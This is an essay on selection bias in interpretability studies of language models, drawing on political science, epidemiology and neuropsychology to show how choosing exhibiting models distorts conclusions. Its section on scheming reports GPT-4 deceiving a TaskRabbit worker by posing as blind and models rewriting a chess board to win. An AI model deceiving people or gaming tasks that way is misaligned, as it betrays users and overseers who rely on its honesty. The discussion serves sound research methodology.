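# Selection bias when interpretability studies choose models because they show a behaviour

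## What it means to choose a model for its behaviour

Interpretability is the branch of artificial intelligence research that studies the internal parts of trained neural networks to explain their outputs. A study usually starts from a behaviour, such as a language model refusing a request or adding two numbers correctly. Researchers choose a model that shows the behaviour, then search its internal parts for an explanation. They choose this way because a model without the behaviour seems to offer nothing to explain. As a result, the behaviour they want to explain determines which model they study. Political scientists call this selecting on the dependent variable. It is one source of selection bias, the error that arises when a relation between two things looks different in the selected cases than it would in all the cases the conclusion covers.

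### Behaviour, feature and mechanism

A model here is a trained neural network. It consists of a design (its architecture) and a large set of numbers (its parameters) that training has adjusted to fit a body of data. Training involves chance because the parameters start from random values and the training program usually shuffles the data. A seed is the number that fixes these random draws, so two runs with the same architecture, data and settings but different seeds end with different parameters. The term "seed" can refer to either source of chance. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (Li, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) varied the starting parameters and the order of the data separately, whereas *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025), a study of how small language models handle ambiguous words, compared models that received the same data in the same order and differed only in their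 starting parameters. Models trained the same way except for the seed, or except for one deliberate change, are called sibling models.

Most current language models are transformers, which process text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). A transformer has many similar components called attention heads. For each token, a head computes how much weight to give that token and each earlier one, and passes information along according to those weights. GPT-2 small, a language model OpenAI released in 2019, has 144 heads.

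In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "After Anna and Paul came in, Paul handed the keys to". The model tends to give the right name, "Anna", a task researchers call indirect object identification. The team traced this ability to 26 attention heads, which they sorted into seven classes by function. Completing the sentence is the behaviour, the heads are the internal parts, and the claim that links them is that GPT-2 small uses those heads to complete such sentences. A set of components and the connections between them that carries out a task in this way is called a circuit.

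Other studies work with neurons (single numbers in a model's internal state) or with weighted combinations of neurons. Many authors use the word "feature" only for a combination that represents one recognisable concept, but *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) uses it for any subspace of the internal representation, whether or not a person can interpret it. For comparing models, it is more useful to apply the word still more broadly, to anything inside a model that researchers can define well enough to look for in another model.

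*The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, follows the causality literature and defines a mechanism as a causal chain from a cause to an effect, though it notes that not all interpretability researchers use the term this way. A feature may be a link in such a chain, or it may only accompany one. To tell which, researchers often make a within-model intervention, in which they alter the feature and observe the output. The survey gives the example of a model that refuses a request. The refusal may depend on an internal concept of toxicity, or on something superficial, such as the mention of a particular demographic group. Both could produce the same behaviour on the requests tested so far, but a refusal that depends on the concept of toxicity is much more likely to carry over safely to new requests.

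### Five claims that one finding can seem to support

Two more terms are necessary here. An exhibiting model is one that shows the behaviour under study by a stated test, and a non-exhibiting model is one that took the same test and does not show it. When researchers have found a feature in an exhibiting model and believe it to be part of a mechanism, they may go on to assert any of the following:

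- Existence: there is such a mechanism, and at least one model works this way.
- Production: the mechanism produces the behaviour in the model under study.
- Sharing: other exhibiting models have the same mechanism.
- Difference: the mechanism is why some models show the behaviour and others do not.
- Frequency: a certain share of models show the behaviour.

Wang and colleagues made the existence and production claims about one model, which they name in their paper's title. Whether the circuit also exists elsewhere is a question of sharing. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) observe in *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* that when researchers identify a circuit in GPT-2 small, the field typically does not know whether the same circuit exists in the next larger GPT-2, in a model trained from another seed, or at an earlier stage of the same training run.

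The production and difference claims are easy to confuse because both sound like answers to "why does the model do this?" Biderman and colleagues distinguish between asking why a model gave a particular output on a particular input and asking why it developed the behaviour. They grant that answering the first question is useful, for instance to a company that has to vouch for a product, but they consider the second to be the scientific one. Answering the second requires identifying something about training that, had it gone differently, would have left the model without the behaviour. A complete description of the finished model's mechanisms could answer the first question without answering the second.

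The causes that explain why some models show a behaviour and others do not can also differ from those that explain how common the behaviour is. *Sick individuals and sick populations* (Rose, 1985) makes this distinction in epidemiology, between the causes of individual cases of a disease and the causes of its rate in a population. If everyone has the same exposure to an agent that the disease requires, comparing sick people with healthy people will miss the agent and identify only markers of susceptibility. Models from one recipe likewise all have the same training data. The data may well determine whether one run in ten or one in a thousand shows the behaviour, but they cannot by themselves explain why one run shows it and another does not.

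Loose wording makes it easy to confuse one claim with another. Joshi and colleagues document a similar confusion in claims about single models, again with refusal as the example. If a pattern of internal activity predicts refusals, a researcher can say that refusal is readable from that layer of the network, but not that the layer computes refusal. If changing the activity changes how often the model refuses, the researcher can say so for the conditions tested, but can't yet call the pattern *the* refusal mechanism. They argue that words such as "mechanism", "feature" and "circuit" stand for different quantities in different papers, so evidence for one quantity is mistaken for evidence for another. The sharing and difference claims go a step further, from one model to several, but researchers use the same words for them.

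### One case or a population

In *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, Trott (2025) borrows a distinction long used in psychology between idiographic research, which characterises an individual case, and nomothetic research, which seeks generalisations that hold over a population. Under this distinction, the existence and production claims are idiographic, because one model can confirm them, while the claims about sharing, difference and frequency are nomothetic.

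Trott considers the objection that interpretability is simply idiographic, meaning that it studies individual models for their own sake, and concedes that generalisation would not matter if so. Such work is worth wanting because if millions of people use one model, what happens inside it matters whether or not other models are like it. But he doubts that the field sees itself this way. He points to a 2020 essay in which Olah and colleagues imagined a "periodic table" of visual features that researchers could catalogue across models. The same essay says that if features do not recur across models, the field would have to concentrate on a few models of special importance to society and hope that they stop changing every year.

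A nomothetic claim needs a population, the set of models it is supposed to cover. Trott defines a single member, a "model instance", by its architecture, initial parameters and training data, and says that other dimensions, such as the prompts, could be added. He finds no settled principle for what a representative sample of language models would be. The existing models are not a representative sample, since companies and research groups built them for their own purposes. The simplest population he suggests is a set of models that share an architecture and training data but differ in their random seed, and even then results from one model may not generalise to the others. *Start Making Sense(s)* repeated its experiments across the available seeds of a 14-million-parameter model to check whether its results from one seed would recur in the others.

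### Where selection enters

Researchers most commonly choose a model because it is well known. According to the survey by Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, researchers before 2012 generally built a new model for each study. The field then moved to a shared set of larger pretrained models, and a few of these became standard objects of research. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) chose the four models in *MIB*, a benchmark for comparing interpretability methods, partly for their prominence in the field, along with their size, family and level of capability. They also state that a model should generally perform a task well for a mechanistic analysis to be meaningful, a rule most researchers would accept.

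That rule is selection on the outcome, and the benchmark's scores show how much it can exclude. GPT-2 small correctly answered 92% of the indirect-object items, but only 6% of the multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, 10% of the subtractions and none of the additions. It is therefore an exhibiting model for the first task and a non-exhibiting model for the others, and anyone who wants to know how language models add will study a different model. This is sensible for someone who wants a production claim, because a model that cannot add has no working mechanism for addition to find.

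Researchers may also choose a model after a team has tested many models, or many saved stages of one training run, and then examine the internals of the one with the most striking result. Chance alone can produce such a result, since, as Biderman and colleagues note, random variation near the threshold at which an ability emerges can sort training runs into groups that generalise differently. *Toward Transparent AI* (2022), a survey of methods for interpreting networks, called cherry-picking "harmful and pervasive" because many papers showcase individual, highly successful applications of a technique, often in toy models. That criticism concerns how researchers promote methods, but it also applies to standout models, because a reader who sees only the standout cannot tell how many unremarkable models the team passed over.

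Researchers sometimes train a model to misbehave so that they can study it, rather than waiting for the behaviour to appear. Such a model is called a model organism. Here the selection happens before training begins.

Selection can also happen inside a single model, through the choice of prompts. A team that wants to explain refusals may gather prompts that the model refuses, and a team that studies indirect objects has to decide which sentences count as instances of the task. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) tested the common assumption that examples under one task definition rely on one mechanism. The paper paired variants of the same task, searched for a circuit on each variant separately, and checked how well each circuit accounted for the model's behaviour on the other variant. Across 136 pairs, from four tasks and three models, circuits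 from one variant often failed on the other, and in some pairs this happened in both directions. A circuit may therefore be specific to the prompts that researchers happened to collect, even when the claim concerns only one model.

### Two hundred models from one recipe

Some researchers have studied whole populations of models. Li and colleagues, for example, trained 270 small transformers to judge strings of parentheses. Two rules fitted the training data equally well. The counting rule accepts a string if it has as many opening as closing parentheses, while the nesting rule also requires them to nest properly. All the models reached at least 99% accuracy on new strings of the kind used in training. The team then tested them on strings of a kind absent from training, known as out-of-distribution (OOD) data. These strings, such as "))((", had matching numbers of parentheses but incorrect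 nesting. One cluster of models accepted nearly all of them, as the counting rule requires, and another rejected most of them, as the nesting rule requires.

If the behaviour is following the nesting rule, this population includes models that show it and models that don't, even though they looked alike on the training task. Li and colleagues could therefore distinguish the parts a model needs to carry out a rule from the parts that only correlate with the rule across the population. However, the models also varied in the number of layers, the number of heads per layer and one other training setting, with 15 runs for each combination.

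Suppose researchers train 200 models with the same architecture, data and length of training, changing only the random seed. They test every model for a behaviour, and 20 show it while 180 do not. They then examine the 20 that show it and find the same feature, F, in 18 of them.

The researchers must define F by what it does if they want to identify "the same feature" in different siblings. Trott points out that a head's position within its layer is arbitrary, so there is no reason to expect the first head of the third layer to do the same job in two siblings. F might be a head that puts most of its attention weight on the previous token, wherever it sits in the layer. The population is every run that this recipe could produce, and the 200 runs are a sample from it, provided that nobody chose the seeds based on their results.

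Biderman and colleagues remark that researchers who compare models across seeds implicitly treat whatever is peculiar to one seed as noise to average away. In this example, though, only the seed separates the 20 models from the 180, so anyone who wants to know why these 20 show the behaviour is asking about those peculiarities.

The test found the behaviour in 20 of 200 models, or 10%, before the researchers looked inside any of them. F is present in 18 of those 20, or 90%, but the researchers have not looked for it in the other 180. Saying that F "underlies" the behaviour would be ambiguous, because it could mean that F produces the behaviour, that models showing the behaviour tend to share F, or that F distinguishes them from the other models.

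## The case against explaining a behaviour by what exhibiting models share

Critics of studying only exhibiting models point out that a trait those models all share may be one that all models share. Transformers trained by one recipe have much in common, even when their behaviour differs. If F is a head that puts most of its attention on the previous token, nearly every run of the recipe may acquire one. Finding F in 18 of the 20 exhibiting models would then not explain why those 20 differ from the other 180.

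### Two worlds that look alike from 20 models

Suppose the researchers now search the 180 non-exhibiting models for F. They might find it in 162 (90%), the same share as among the exhibiting models, or in only 18 (10%). Call these the common-F world and the rare-F world.

| | Common-F world | Rare-F world |
|---|---|---|
| Exhibiting models that have F | 18 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
| Non-exhibiting models that have F | 162 of 180 | 18 of 180 |
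| Models with F that show the behaviour | 18 of 180 (10%) | 18 of 36 (50%) |
| Models without F that show the behaviour | 2 of 20 (10%) | 2 of 164 (1.2%) |

In the common-F world, knowing that a model has F does not help predict whether it shows the behaviour. In the rare-F world, a model with F is about 41 times as likely to show the behaviour as a model without F. A team that examines just the 20 exhibiting models sees only the top row of the table, which is the same in both worlds.

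Examining the 20 models more carefully would not help, because the missing number does not concern them. Write B for the behaviour. The team has measured P(F | B), the probability that a model has F given that it shows the behaviour, and found it to be 0.9. The claim that F distinguishes exhibiting models from the rest concerns the reverse probability, P(B | F), and whether it exceeds the probability of the behaviour without F. Bayes' rule connects the two:

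P(B | F) = P(F | B) × P(B) / P(F)

The team knows that P(B) is 0.1 because it tested all 200 models for the behaviour. It does not know P(F), the share of all models that have the feature. In the common-F world, P(F) is 0.9, so P(B | F) is 0.1. In the rare-F world, P(F) is 0.18, so P(B | F) is 0.5.

Finding F in 18 of the 20 exhibiting models is also compatible with F making the behaviour less likely. If all 180 non-exhibiting models had F, then 9% of the 198 models with F would show the behaviour, as would both models without F. Two models are weak evidence, but they would support the opposite of what the team was about to conclude.

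This argument counts against the claim that F explains why some models show the behaviour and others don't, but not against the claim that F helps to produce it. If F is also common among models without the behaviour, it could still help to produce the behaviour, like a disease agent that everyone in a population encounters. If F is rare among those models, it could merely accompany whatever actually separates the two groups.

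### Labour repression and economic growth

Political scientists had the same problem when studying countries. In the 1970s and 1980s, scholars who wanted to know why some developing countries had grown so much faster than others usually studied a handful of successes, most often Taiwan, South Korea, Singapore, Brazil and Mexico. All five governments tightly controlled workers and prevented most expressions of discontent during the years of fastest growth. Many scholars concluded that repressing labour contributes to growth. They also offered plausible mechanisms, for instance that a quiet workforce attracts foreign investment, or that an export industry needs skilled workers who are cheap and disciplined.

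Geddes (1990), in *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get*, checked whether the pattern held beyond the chosen successes. Her population was the non-Communist developing countries for which the World Bank collected data, plus Taiwan. She left out Communist countries because the theory applied only to capitalist or mixed economies. She also left out rich oil exporters, very small countries and countries that had spent more than a third of the period in civil war, because these conditions could strongly affect growth for reasons unrelated to labour. She took each country's growth in income per head from 1960 to 1982 and used the US State Department's human rights reports to score its labour repression from 1 to 4. India and Jamaica, which had free unions and fairly frequent legal strikes, scored 1, while South Korea and Brazil scored 3. Syria scored 4, given where unions were illegal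 or wholly under government control, strikes were impossible in practice, or violence against workers was very severe.

The five favourite cases all had moderately high repression, and among them repression was unrelated to growth. Geddes points out that such a sample can lead to two opposite mistakes. Someone who calculated a correlation would dismiss repression as irrelevant, while someone who compared the cases in words would see that all five were repressive and call repression the cause. The five cases contain too little information to support either conclusion.

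The East Asian countries seemed to offer better support, since a straight-line relation with labour repression accounted for 56% of the variation in their growth (an r-squared of .56). But East Asian economies grew by an average of 5.2% a year in this period, compared with 2.2% in Latin America, 1.4% in South Asia and 1.0% in Africa, so choosing countries from East Asia was an indirect way of choosing countries that grew fast. When Geddes plotted all developing countries, the r-squared fell to .07 and the slope became slightly negative. Governments in slow-growing countries repressed labour just as often as those in fast-growing ones.

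An interpretability study can select for a behaviour even if nobody tests for it in advance. A team may take all its models from one developer's family because the software for examining them is convenient. If that family shows the behaviour unusually often, the effect is much the same as choosing models because they show it.

Some of the theories Geddes tested applied only to countries that had already reached a certain stage of industrialisation, so she repeated the test on countries at least as advanced as South Korea. She again found no straight-line relation between repression and growth. There was a faint sign that moderate repression might help growth and extreme repression harm it, but it faded when she lowered the threshold to include a few more countries.

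Geddes also warns that her test cannot show the hypothesis to be false, since a relation might emerge after controlling for other influences on growth. Another weakness is that her repression scores rest on reports about 1980 and 1988, which fall near the end of the growth period or after it. These reservations limit what we can conclude from the test about labour and growth, but they do not justify the original inference, because the five successes would have looked the same whether or not repression was equally common among the failures.

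### A disputed case: the causes of revolutions

Adding contrasting cases helps only with the parts of an explanation that those cases test. Theda Skocpol's *States and Social Revolutions* (1979) explained the French, Russian and Chinese revolutions by a chain of events that begins when foreign military pressure drives officials to attempt reforms. If the dominant class has its own wealth and a share of political power, it resists, and the elite splits. If peasants live in villages that run their own affairs, they use the split to rebel.

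Skocpol also looked at countries that had no revolution. Prussia and Japan faced serious military threats, but their dominant classes lacked the independence to block reform. In Britain in the 1640s and Germany in 1848 the elite split, but villages had too little autonomy for peasants to take advantage of the division. Geddes considers this a better design than the studies of economic growth, but she objects that no contrasting case tests the first step in Skocpol's causal argument, the claim that defeats and foreign threats contributed to virtually all revolutionary crises.

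To test that link, she chose nine Latin American countries that already had the social structure Skocpol described, including Mexico, Peru and Bolivia. She counted a country as threatened if it lost a war and was also invaded or lost territory, and she allowed 20 years for a revolution to follow. Of eight such defeats, only one was followed by a revolution, in Bolivia, which lost a war in 1935 and had a revolution in 1952. The revolutions in Mexico in 1910 and Nicaragua in 1979 did not follow such a defeat.

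How much this damages Skocpol's argument depends on what she was claiming. If she meant that foreign threats usually set off a revolution where the social structure is right, seven failures out of eight is a poor record. If she meant only that threats are necessary for revolution, defeats without revolutions are irrelevant, and only Mexico and Nicaragua could count against her. Geddes accepts that even those two do not refute the claim, because her own threshold for a threat was so high that both countries may have faced real pressure below it. A lower threshold might reclassify them, but Geddes argues that it would also add dozens of country-years in which a threatened country had no revolution. She also grants that scholars can disagree about whether the villages in these countries were autonomous enough for the comparison to be fair.

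The claim that F "underlies" a behaviour is open to the same dispute. If it means that F is necessary for the behaviour, the two models that show the behaviour without F refute it, while the models that have F but don't show the behaviour are consistent with it.

### Cases that disappear before anyone compares them

Even a sample that includes failures as well as successes can be biased, because some failures may have vanished already. Overlooking the cases that some filter has removed is called survivorship bias. In a hypothetical example from Geddes, every state that failed to adopt a certain military innovation in the sixteenth century lost its wars and became part of another state. A historian who randomly sampled eighteenth-century states would find the innovation in all of them, and so would have no evidence of how much it had mattered.

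Abandoned training runs can have the same effect. Researchers often stop a run that becomes unstable or ceases to improve, and they seldom keep the resulting model for study. If runs without F tend to fail in this way, nearly all the finished models will have F, whether or not they show the behaviour. Researchers who carefully compare the finished models will find F common in both groups and may conclude that it is unimportant. They would need the abandoned runs to see that F is what allowed the others to finish.

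Selective publication adds a different bias. Suppose that ten teams each search a different exhibiting model for F. Three find it, and the other seven find nothing they can explain and publish nothing. A reader of the literature sees F in three models out of three, when the true figure is three out of ten. This biases the evidence for the claim that exhibiting models share F, which a study of exhibiting models alone could otherwise test. The bias is also hard to detect, because later authors cannot count unpublished failures.

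Picking a standout from many models also creates selection bias, which grows with the number of models examined. Suppose an internal pattern striking enough to deserve a paper appears by chance in one in every hundred models. A team that examines one model has a 1% chance of seeing it, while a team that examines 200 has a probability of 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%, of seeing it at least once.

Researchers can make the same mistake when choosing which period to study. Geddes describes an essay by the economist Albert Hirschman, who argued that competing social groups eventually learn that pushing up prices is futile, and that inflation then subsides. His evidence came from Chile and ended in 1961. Inflation there was 33% in both 1958 and 1959, then 5% in 1960 and 10% in 1961. When Geddes extended the series to 1972, she found no sign of such learning, and the two low years looked like the temporary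 result of one government's policies. A researcher who studies a training checkpoint because the behaviour peaks there runs a similar risk, since the next checkpoint may not support the explanation.

### Striking results from random damage

The closest precedent in neural networks comes from the study of brain damage. Neuropsychologists try to discover how the mind divides its work by observing which abilities patients lose. If a patient can still do task B but can no longer do task A, that is weak evidence that the tasks depend on separate parts of the mind, or modules, because A may simply be harder. Similarly, a person with an injured knee may be able to walk but not run, even though both use the knee. The evidence looks much stronger if a second patient can do A but not B, because difficulty cannot explain both cases. Researchers call this pair of cases a double dissociation, and many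 have taken it as a sign of separate modules.

In the 1990s several researchers tested this reasoning on artificial networks, which they could damage repeatedly. *Double Dissociation Without Modularity* (Plaut, 1995) compared how well a network read concrete and abstract words after damage. According to *Double Dissociations Emerge in a Flat Attractor Network* (Malharin, Mancini and Magnuson, 2024), damage to the connections leading from a word's spelling mainly impaired abstract words, and damage to a set of connections that refined its meaning mainly impaired concrete words, but random damage in either place could produce either impairment. So one could not infer from opposite impairments in two networks that the damage lay in different places, let alone that each kind of word had its own module.

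Another simulation repeated the damage on a much larger scale. Juola and Plunkett (1998), in *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much*, trained a network to form English plurals and past tenses, both regular ("house" to "houses") and irregular ("mouse" to "mice"). The network had a single route from input to output, with no separate machinery for irregular words. In each of 1,065 trials, they started from the same trained network and removed a random 3% of its connections, so the trials differed only in which connections were removed. They scored each damaged network on each class of word as a percentage of the undamaged network's score.

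The damaged networks' scores formed a skewed bell curve, with most networks moderately impaired, a few barely affected and a few doing very badly. Scores for different classes of word were only loosely correlated, so some networks kept most of their irregular nouns but lost many regular verbs, while others did the reverse. Two networks from opposite extremes would have made a convincing double dissociation in a journal, although they began as the same network and suffered the same amount of damage.

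Juola and Plunkett compare the situation to a neurologist's in an emergency ward. Most patients with head injuries have no interesting combination of symptoms, and the ones described in journal articles are unusual. These patients show how things can go wrong, but not how they usually do. Juola and Plunkett suggest that their argument may be a reason not to rely heavily on individual cases in psychology generally, though neuropsychologists who study single patients defend the practice.

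The simulation may make chance look more powerful than it is. The undamaged network got only 20 of its 26 irregular nouns right, so each noun gained or lost moved a score by five percentage points, and a few lucky words could produce a large contrast. The small number of words cannot be the whole explanation, because opposite impairments also appeared between regular nouns and regular verbs, and the network was trained on more than 2,000 regular nouns and more than 800 regular verbs. The paper establishes that chance can produce double dissociations, but not how often, because it shows the contrasts in scatter plots without counting them.

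Network size also affects the results. In a small network, a single connection may contribute a large part of an output, so removing it can shift performance erratically in either direction. In larger networks, more connections usually contribute to each output, and some modellers have found that double dissociations seen in small networks vanish in larger ones. Figures from these simulations can't be assumed to hold for modern language models.

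Malharin and colleagues repeated the test in a network with very little structure in which modules could form. It had one layer for a word's spelling, one for its meaning, and only two sets of connections, one from spelling to meaning and one among the meaning units. They trained ten networks from different random starting points on 60 concrete and 20 abstract words. They then made ten copies of each network, for a total of 100 simulated patients, and removed between 10% and 80% of the connections in one set or the other in each copy.

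Damage to the connections from spelling to meaning made most of the damaged copies worse on abstract words than on concrete ones, but at every level of damage some copies showed the reverse. The random starting point made no visible difference, as the results for copies of all ten networks were intermixed. The paper counts this as a double dissociation, though by a lenient standard, since any copy that did worse on concrete words qualifies and none of the networks differed much from the rest. Damage to the connections among the units for meaning had a more consistent effect, leading only to worse performance on concrete words.

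That second result is more useful for interpretability. The network had a partial division of labour that nobody had built in, and it was visible because there were 100 patients to examine. A single patient with trouble on concrete words could have come from either kind of damage. The pattern across all the patients distinguished effects of the network's organisation from effects of which connections happened to be lost. A team with 200 sibling models can draw the same distinction if it reports them all, but not if it presents only the two most dramatic.

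### Anecdotes about scheming

Selection bias can be as severe when researchers choose among the outputs of a single model. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, makes this criticism of research on scheming, in which AI systems covertly and strategically pursue goals their developers did not intend. The paper compares that research with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. The ape researchers collected impressive moments, most famously the chimpanzee Washoe signing "water" and "bird" when she first saw a swan, but did not work out how often such combinations would occur by chance among everything else she signed.

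The psychologist Herbert Terrace hoped to show that his chimpanzee, Nim, could use language, and he eventually recorded every exchange between Nim and its trainers. The full record showed that the trainers had been prompting Nim without realising it. It also included a string of 16 signs that did little more than repeat a request for an orange. Terrace's analysis led to the collapse of the research programme.

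Summerfield and colleagues cite a well-known story about GPT-4, a language model OpenAI released in 2023, as a modern counterpart. According to OpenAI's report, GPT-4 tried to hire a worker on the website TaskRabbit to solve a test designed to keep out automated programs, and deceived the worker by posing as a blind person. People who repeat the story often leave out that a researcher suggested TaskRabbit and did the browsing for the model. The prompts and transcript are not public, so outsiders cannot tell what other help the model had.

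The paper recommends that researchers who give an example of a behaviour also report how often it occurred and in what circumstances. In one chess study it discusses, OpenAI's model o3 tried to rewrite the board in 74% of games against a strong chess program, and DeepSeek R1 did so in 8%. One transcript from each model would have made them look equally inclined to cheat. The study also counted unexpected moves as cheating, though Summerfield and colleagues point out that these may just be bad moves.

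They anticipate the reply that a single example is enough when the worry is a worst case. They agree that examples can draw attention to a risk, but compare relying on them to judging whether a tennis player is a cheat after he calls one good serve out, when it would take repeated observation to distinguish cheating from a mistake.

One researcher who had worked on four of the criticised papers accepted much of this in a published reply. He agrees that studies of how readily a model misbehaves need control conditions, because a suitable instruction can make a model show almost any tendency. He defends single examples for two narrower purposes. One example can show that a model is capable of a sufficiently sophisticated action, if luck can't plausibly explain it. One failure is also enough, when testers are trying to break a safeguard, to refute the claim that the model always follows its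 developer's rules.

The two sides therefore disagree less than the comparison with apes suggests. Both would accept one transcript as evidence that a behaviour exists, but not as evidence of how often it occurs. Summerfield and colleagues write mainly about what models say and do, but the same problem affects researchers who look for the mechanism behind a memorable transcript. If the output was a rare accident of one prompt, a feature that was active at that moment may also have been active during thousands of unremarkable outputs.

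## How selection distorts relations among the chosen models

The critics' second argument is that selection can also distort relations between variables within the chosen set of models. A team that accepts the earlier criticisms might stop asking what sets exhibiting models apart and study only the differences among them. It could ask whether models with a stronger version of some feature show the behaviour more strongly, or whether two features tend to occur together. These questions look safer because they concern only models the team has examined. *Collider scope* (Munafò, Tilling and colleagues, 2017) describes a similar assumption in large studies of human health, where researchers accept that an unrepresentative sample gives the wrong rates but often assume that it has little effect on relations between variables.

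### A cut-off flattens the slope

Truncation means keeping only cases whose outcome lies above or below a cut-off. *Insights and Pitfalls* (Collier and Mahoney, 1996), a paper on how political scientists choose cases, illustrates its effect with a scatter plot of a cause X and an outcome Y. A line fitted to all the cases has a slope of .77, but the slope falls to .18 when only cases with an outcome of 120 or more are kept.

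They suggest imagining the cases as regional governments, with X as the strength of civic life and Y as the quality of government. A region with weak civic life gets into the truncated sample only if something else, such as a modern economy, has raised its government's score above 120, while a region with strong civic life can reach that score with less help from other factors. Most of the remaining cases therefore lie above the original line, and an analyst who sees only these cases will underestimate how much civic life matters.

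Suppose a feature has a strength of 0, 10 or 20, all other influences on the behaviour together contribute 0, 10 or 20, and each combination occurs in one of nine models. A model's score for the behaviour is the sum of the two. Across all nine models, the average score rises by 10 for every 10 points of feature strength. If a study keeps only the models that score at least 20, one has a feature strength of 0 and scores 20, two have a strength of 10 and average 25, and three have a strength of 20 and average 30. The average score now rises by only 5 for every 10 points of feature strength, so the feature's effect seems half as large, though it works the same way in every model. This happens because models with a weaker feature need stronger other influences to reach the cut-off, so those influences average 20, 15 and 10 in the three groups.

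In the regression equation Y = a + bX + e, the error term e stands for everything that affects the outcome Y apart from X. Collier and Mahoney say that, in general, selection causes bias when it is correlated with this error term. Among cases with the same X, those with higher outcomes are then more likely to be selected (or less likely, if selection favours low outcomes).

Researchers avoid this bias if they choose models by the cause, feature strength, and then measure the behaviour, provided the relation is linear. If the team keeps the six models with a feature strength of 10 or 20, whatever their behaviour, the average scores are 20 and 30, and the slope is correct. If the relation is curved, the slope depends on which range of feature strength they choose.

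Truncation is another reason to distrust the lack of correlation among the five fast-growing countries that Geddes re-examined, but it does not always hide an effect. With a single cause, truncation leads to an underestimate on average, but with several causes, Collier and Mahoney say only that underestimates are frequent. Because bias is an average error, a particular comparison within a truncated sample may still be right by luck.

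Including weaker cases can improve the explanation of differences among strong ones, so selection matters even to researchers who care only about the strongest cases and don't want to generalise. Collier and Mahoney compare two governments from a sample that excludes weaker ones. One has nearly the lowest score in that sample and the other nearly the highest. The line fitted to the sample attributes little of the gap between them to civic life, whereas the line fitted to all the cases accounts for almost the whole gap, because both governments lie about equally far above that second line.

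This answer assumes that civic life has the same effect at every level of performance. Collier and Mahoney accept that researchers may have good reason to doubt this, since what separates excellent governments from good ones may differ from what separates good ones from poor ones. In that case, they think a narrower comparison may be better, even if it introduces some selection bias. A narrower comparison could also be better when a feature affects a behaviour only in models above a certain level of ability.

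### Two independent features that seem to exclude each other

In the nine-model example, the feature and the other influences were unrelated before the cut-off created a relation between them. The same thing can happen to two features that a team has measured.

Suppose researchers train 1,000 models. Feature A is present in 200 of them, feature C is also present in 200, and the two features are independent. On average, 40 models will have both features, 160 will have only A, 160 will have only C and 640 will have neither. Suppose also that a model shows the behaviour if and only if it has at least one of these features, and that the researchers examine only the 360 models that show it.

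Of the 200 exhibiting models with C, 40 (20%) also have A. All 160 exhibiting models without C have A, because a model with neither feature would not show the behaviour. Among the exhibiting models, 5/9 have A, 5/9 have C and 1/9 have both. The covariance is 1/9 − (5/9 × 5/9) = −16/81, and the variance of each feature is 5/9 × 4/9 = 20/81. Dividing the covariance by the variance gives a correlation of −0.8, although the correlation across all 1,000 models is zero.

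The selection rule produces that correlation by guaranteeing that every chosen model without C has A. Models with C have A exactly as often as models in general do, so the correlation is not evidence that one feature suppresses the other. Nor does it show that A and C are rival mechanisms, where a model that develops one has less room or need for the other, though a researcher could easily draw either conclusion.

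If developers mistakenly believed that A suppressed C, they might encourage A during training to try to get rid of C. They would end up with more models that show the behaviour, and C would be as common as before.

### When the distortion vanishes

A variable with two causes is called a collider because the arrows from both causes meet at it in a diagram. Selecting on a collider can make its causes look negatively related, but the effect depends on how they combine. The table below adds two other rules for the same 1,000 models. Under the first, the chance of the behaviour is 10% without either feature. A triples that chance and C doubles it, so it is 60% with both. Under the second, models with both features always show the behaviour, and 5% of all other models show it for unrelated reasons.

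| | All models | Exhibiting, if either feature suffices | Exhibiting, if A triples and C doubles the chance | Exhibiting, if both are needed, with 5% exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither feature | 640 | 0 | 64 | 32 |
| A only | 160 | 160 | 48 | 8 |
| C only | 160 | 160 | 32 | 8 |
| Both | 40 | 40 | 24 | 40 |
| Share of models with C that have A | 20% | 20% | 43% | 83% |
| Share of models without C that have A | 20% | 100% | 43% | 20% |

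When A triples the chance and C doubles it, selection makes A more common but leaves it unrelated to C. This happens whenever the probability of the behaviour is a product of a term that depends only on A and a term that depends only on C. The proof is short. Write a and c for the presence or absence of the two features, B for the behaviour, and g(a) × h(c) for the probability of B in models with that combination. Because the features are independent in the population, Bayes' rule gives

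P(a, c | B) = P(a) × P(c) × g(a) × h(c) / P(B)

P(B) is the sum of P(a) × P(c) × g(a) × h(c) over all four combinations, and this sum is itself a product, G × H, where G is the sum of P(a) × g(a) and H is the sum of P(c) × h(c). Therefore

P(a, c | B) = [P(a) × g(a) / G] × [P(c) × h(c) / H]

The first bracket depends only on a and the second only on c, so A and C are independent among the exhibiting models.

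*The Magnitude and Direction of Collider Bias for Binary Variables* (Nguyen, Dafoe and Ogburn, 2016) gives a rule that covers all three cases in the table. The rule compares two products. The first is the probability of the behaviour with both features times the probability with neither, and the second is the probability with A alone times the probability with C alone. If the first product is smaller, the features will be negatively related among exhibiting models, and if it is larger, positively related. If the products are equal, as in the middle case (0.6 × 0.1 = 0.3 × 0.2), selection creates no relation. In the last case, 1 × 0.05 is greater than 0.05 × 0.05, so a team would find A and C together and might suppose that one causes the other.

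The product rule is plausible when a behaviour takes two steps, with A affecting only the first and C only the second. For example, a model might have to recognise a certain kind of situation and then act on it. The rule is not plausible when A and C are separate routes to the behaviour. The probability of *not* showing the behaviour is then a product, because a model lacks the behaviour only if both routes fail.

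*A Structural Approach to Selection Bias* (Hernán, Hernández-Díaz and Robins, 2004) gives a medical example. Suppose an operation affects the risk of dying from a tumour, a genetic variant affects the risk of dying from a heart attack, and the two kinds of death are independent. If the operation and the variant are initially unrelated, they remain unrelated among the survivors but become related among the dead. Similarly, if two unrelated causes produce a behaviour independently, they remain unrelated among models that don't show the behaviour but become related among those that do, which are the models researchers usually examine.

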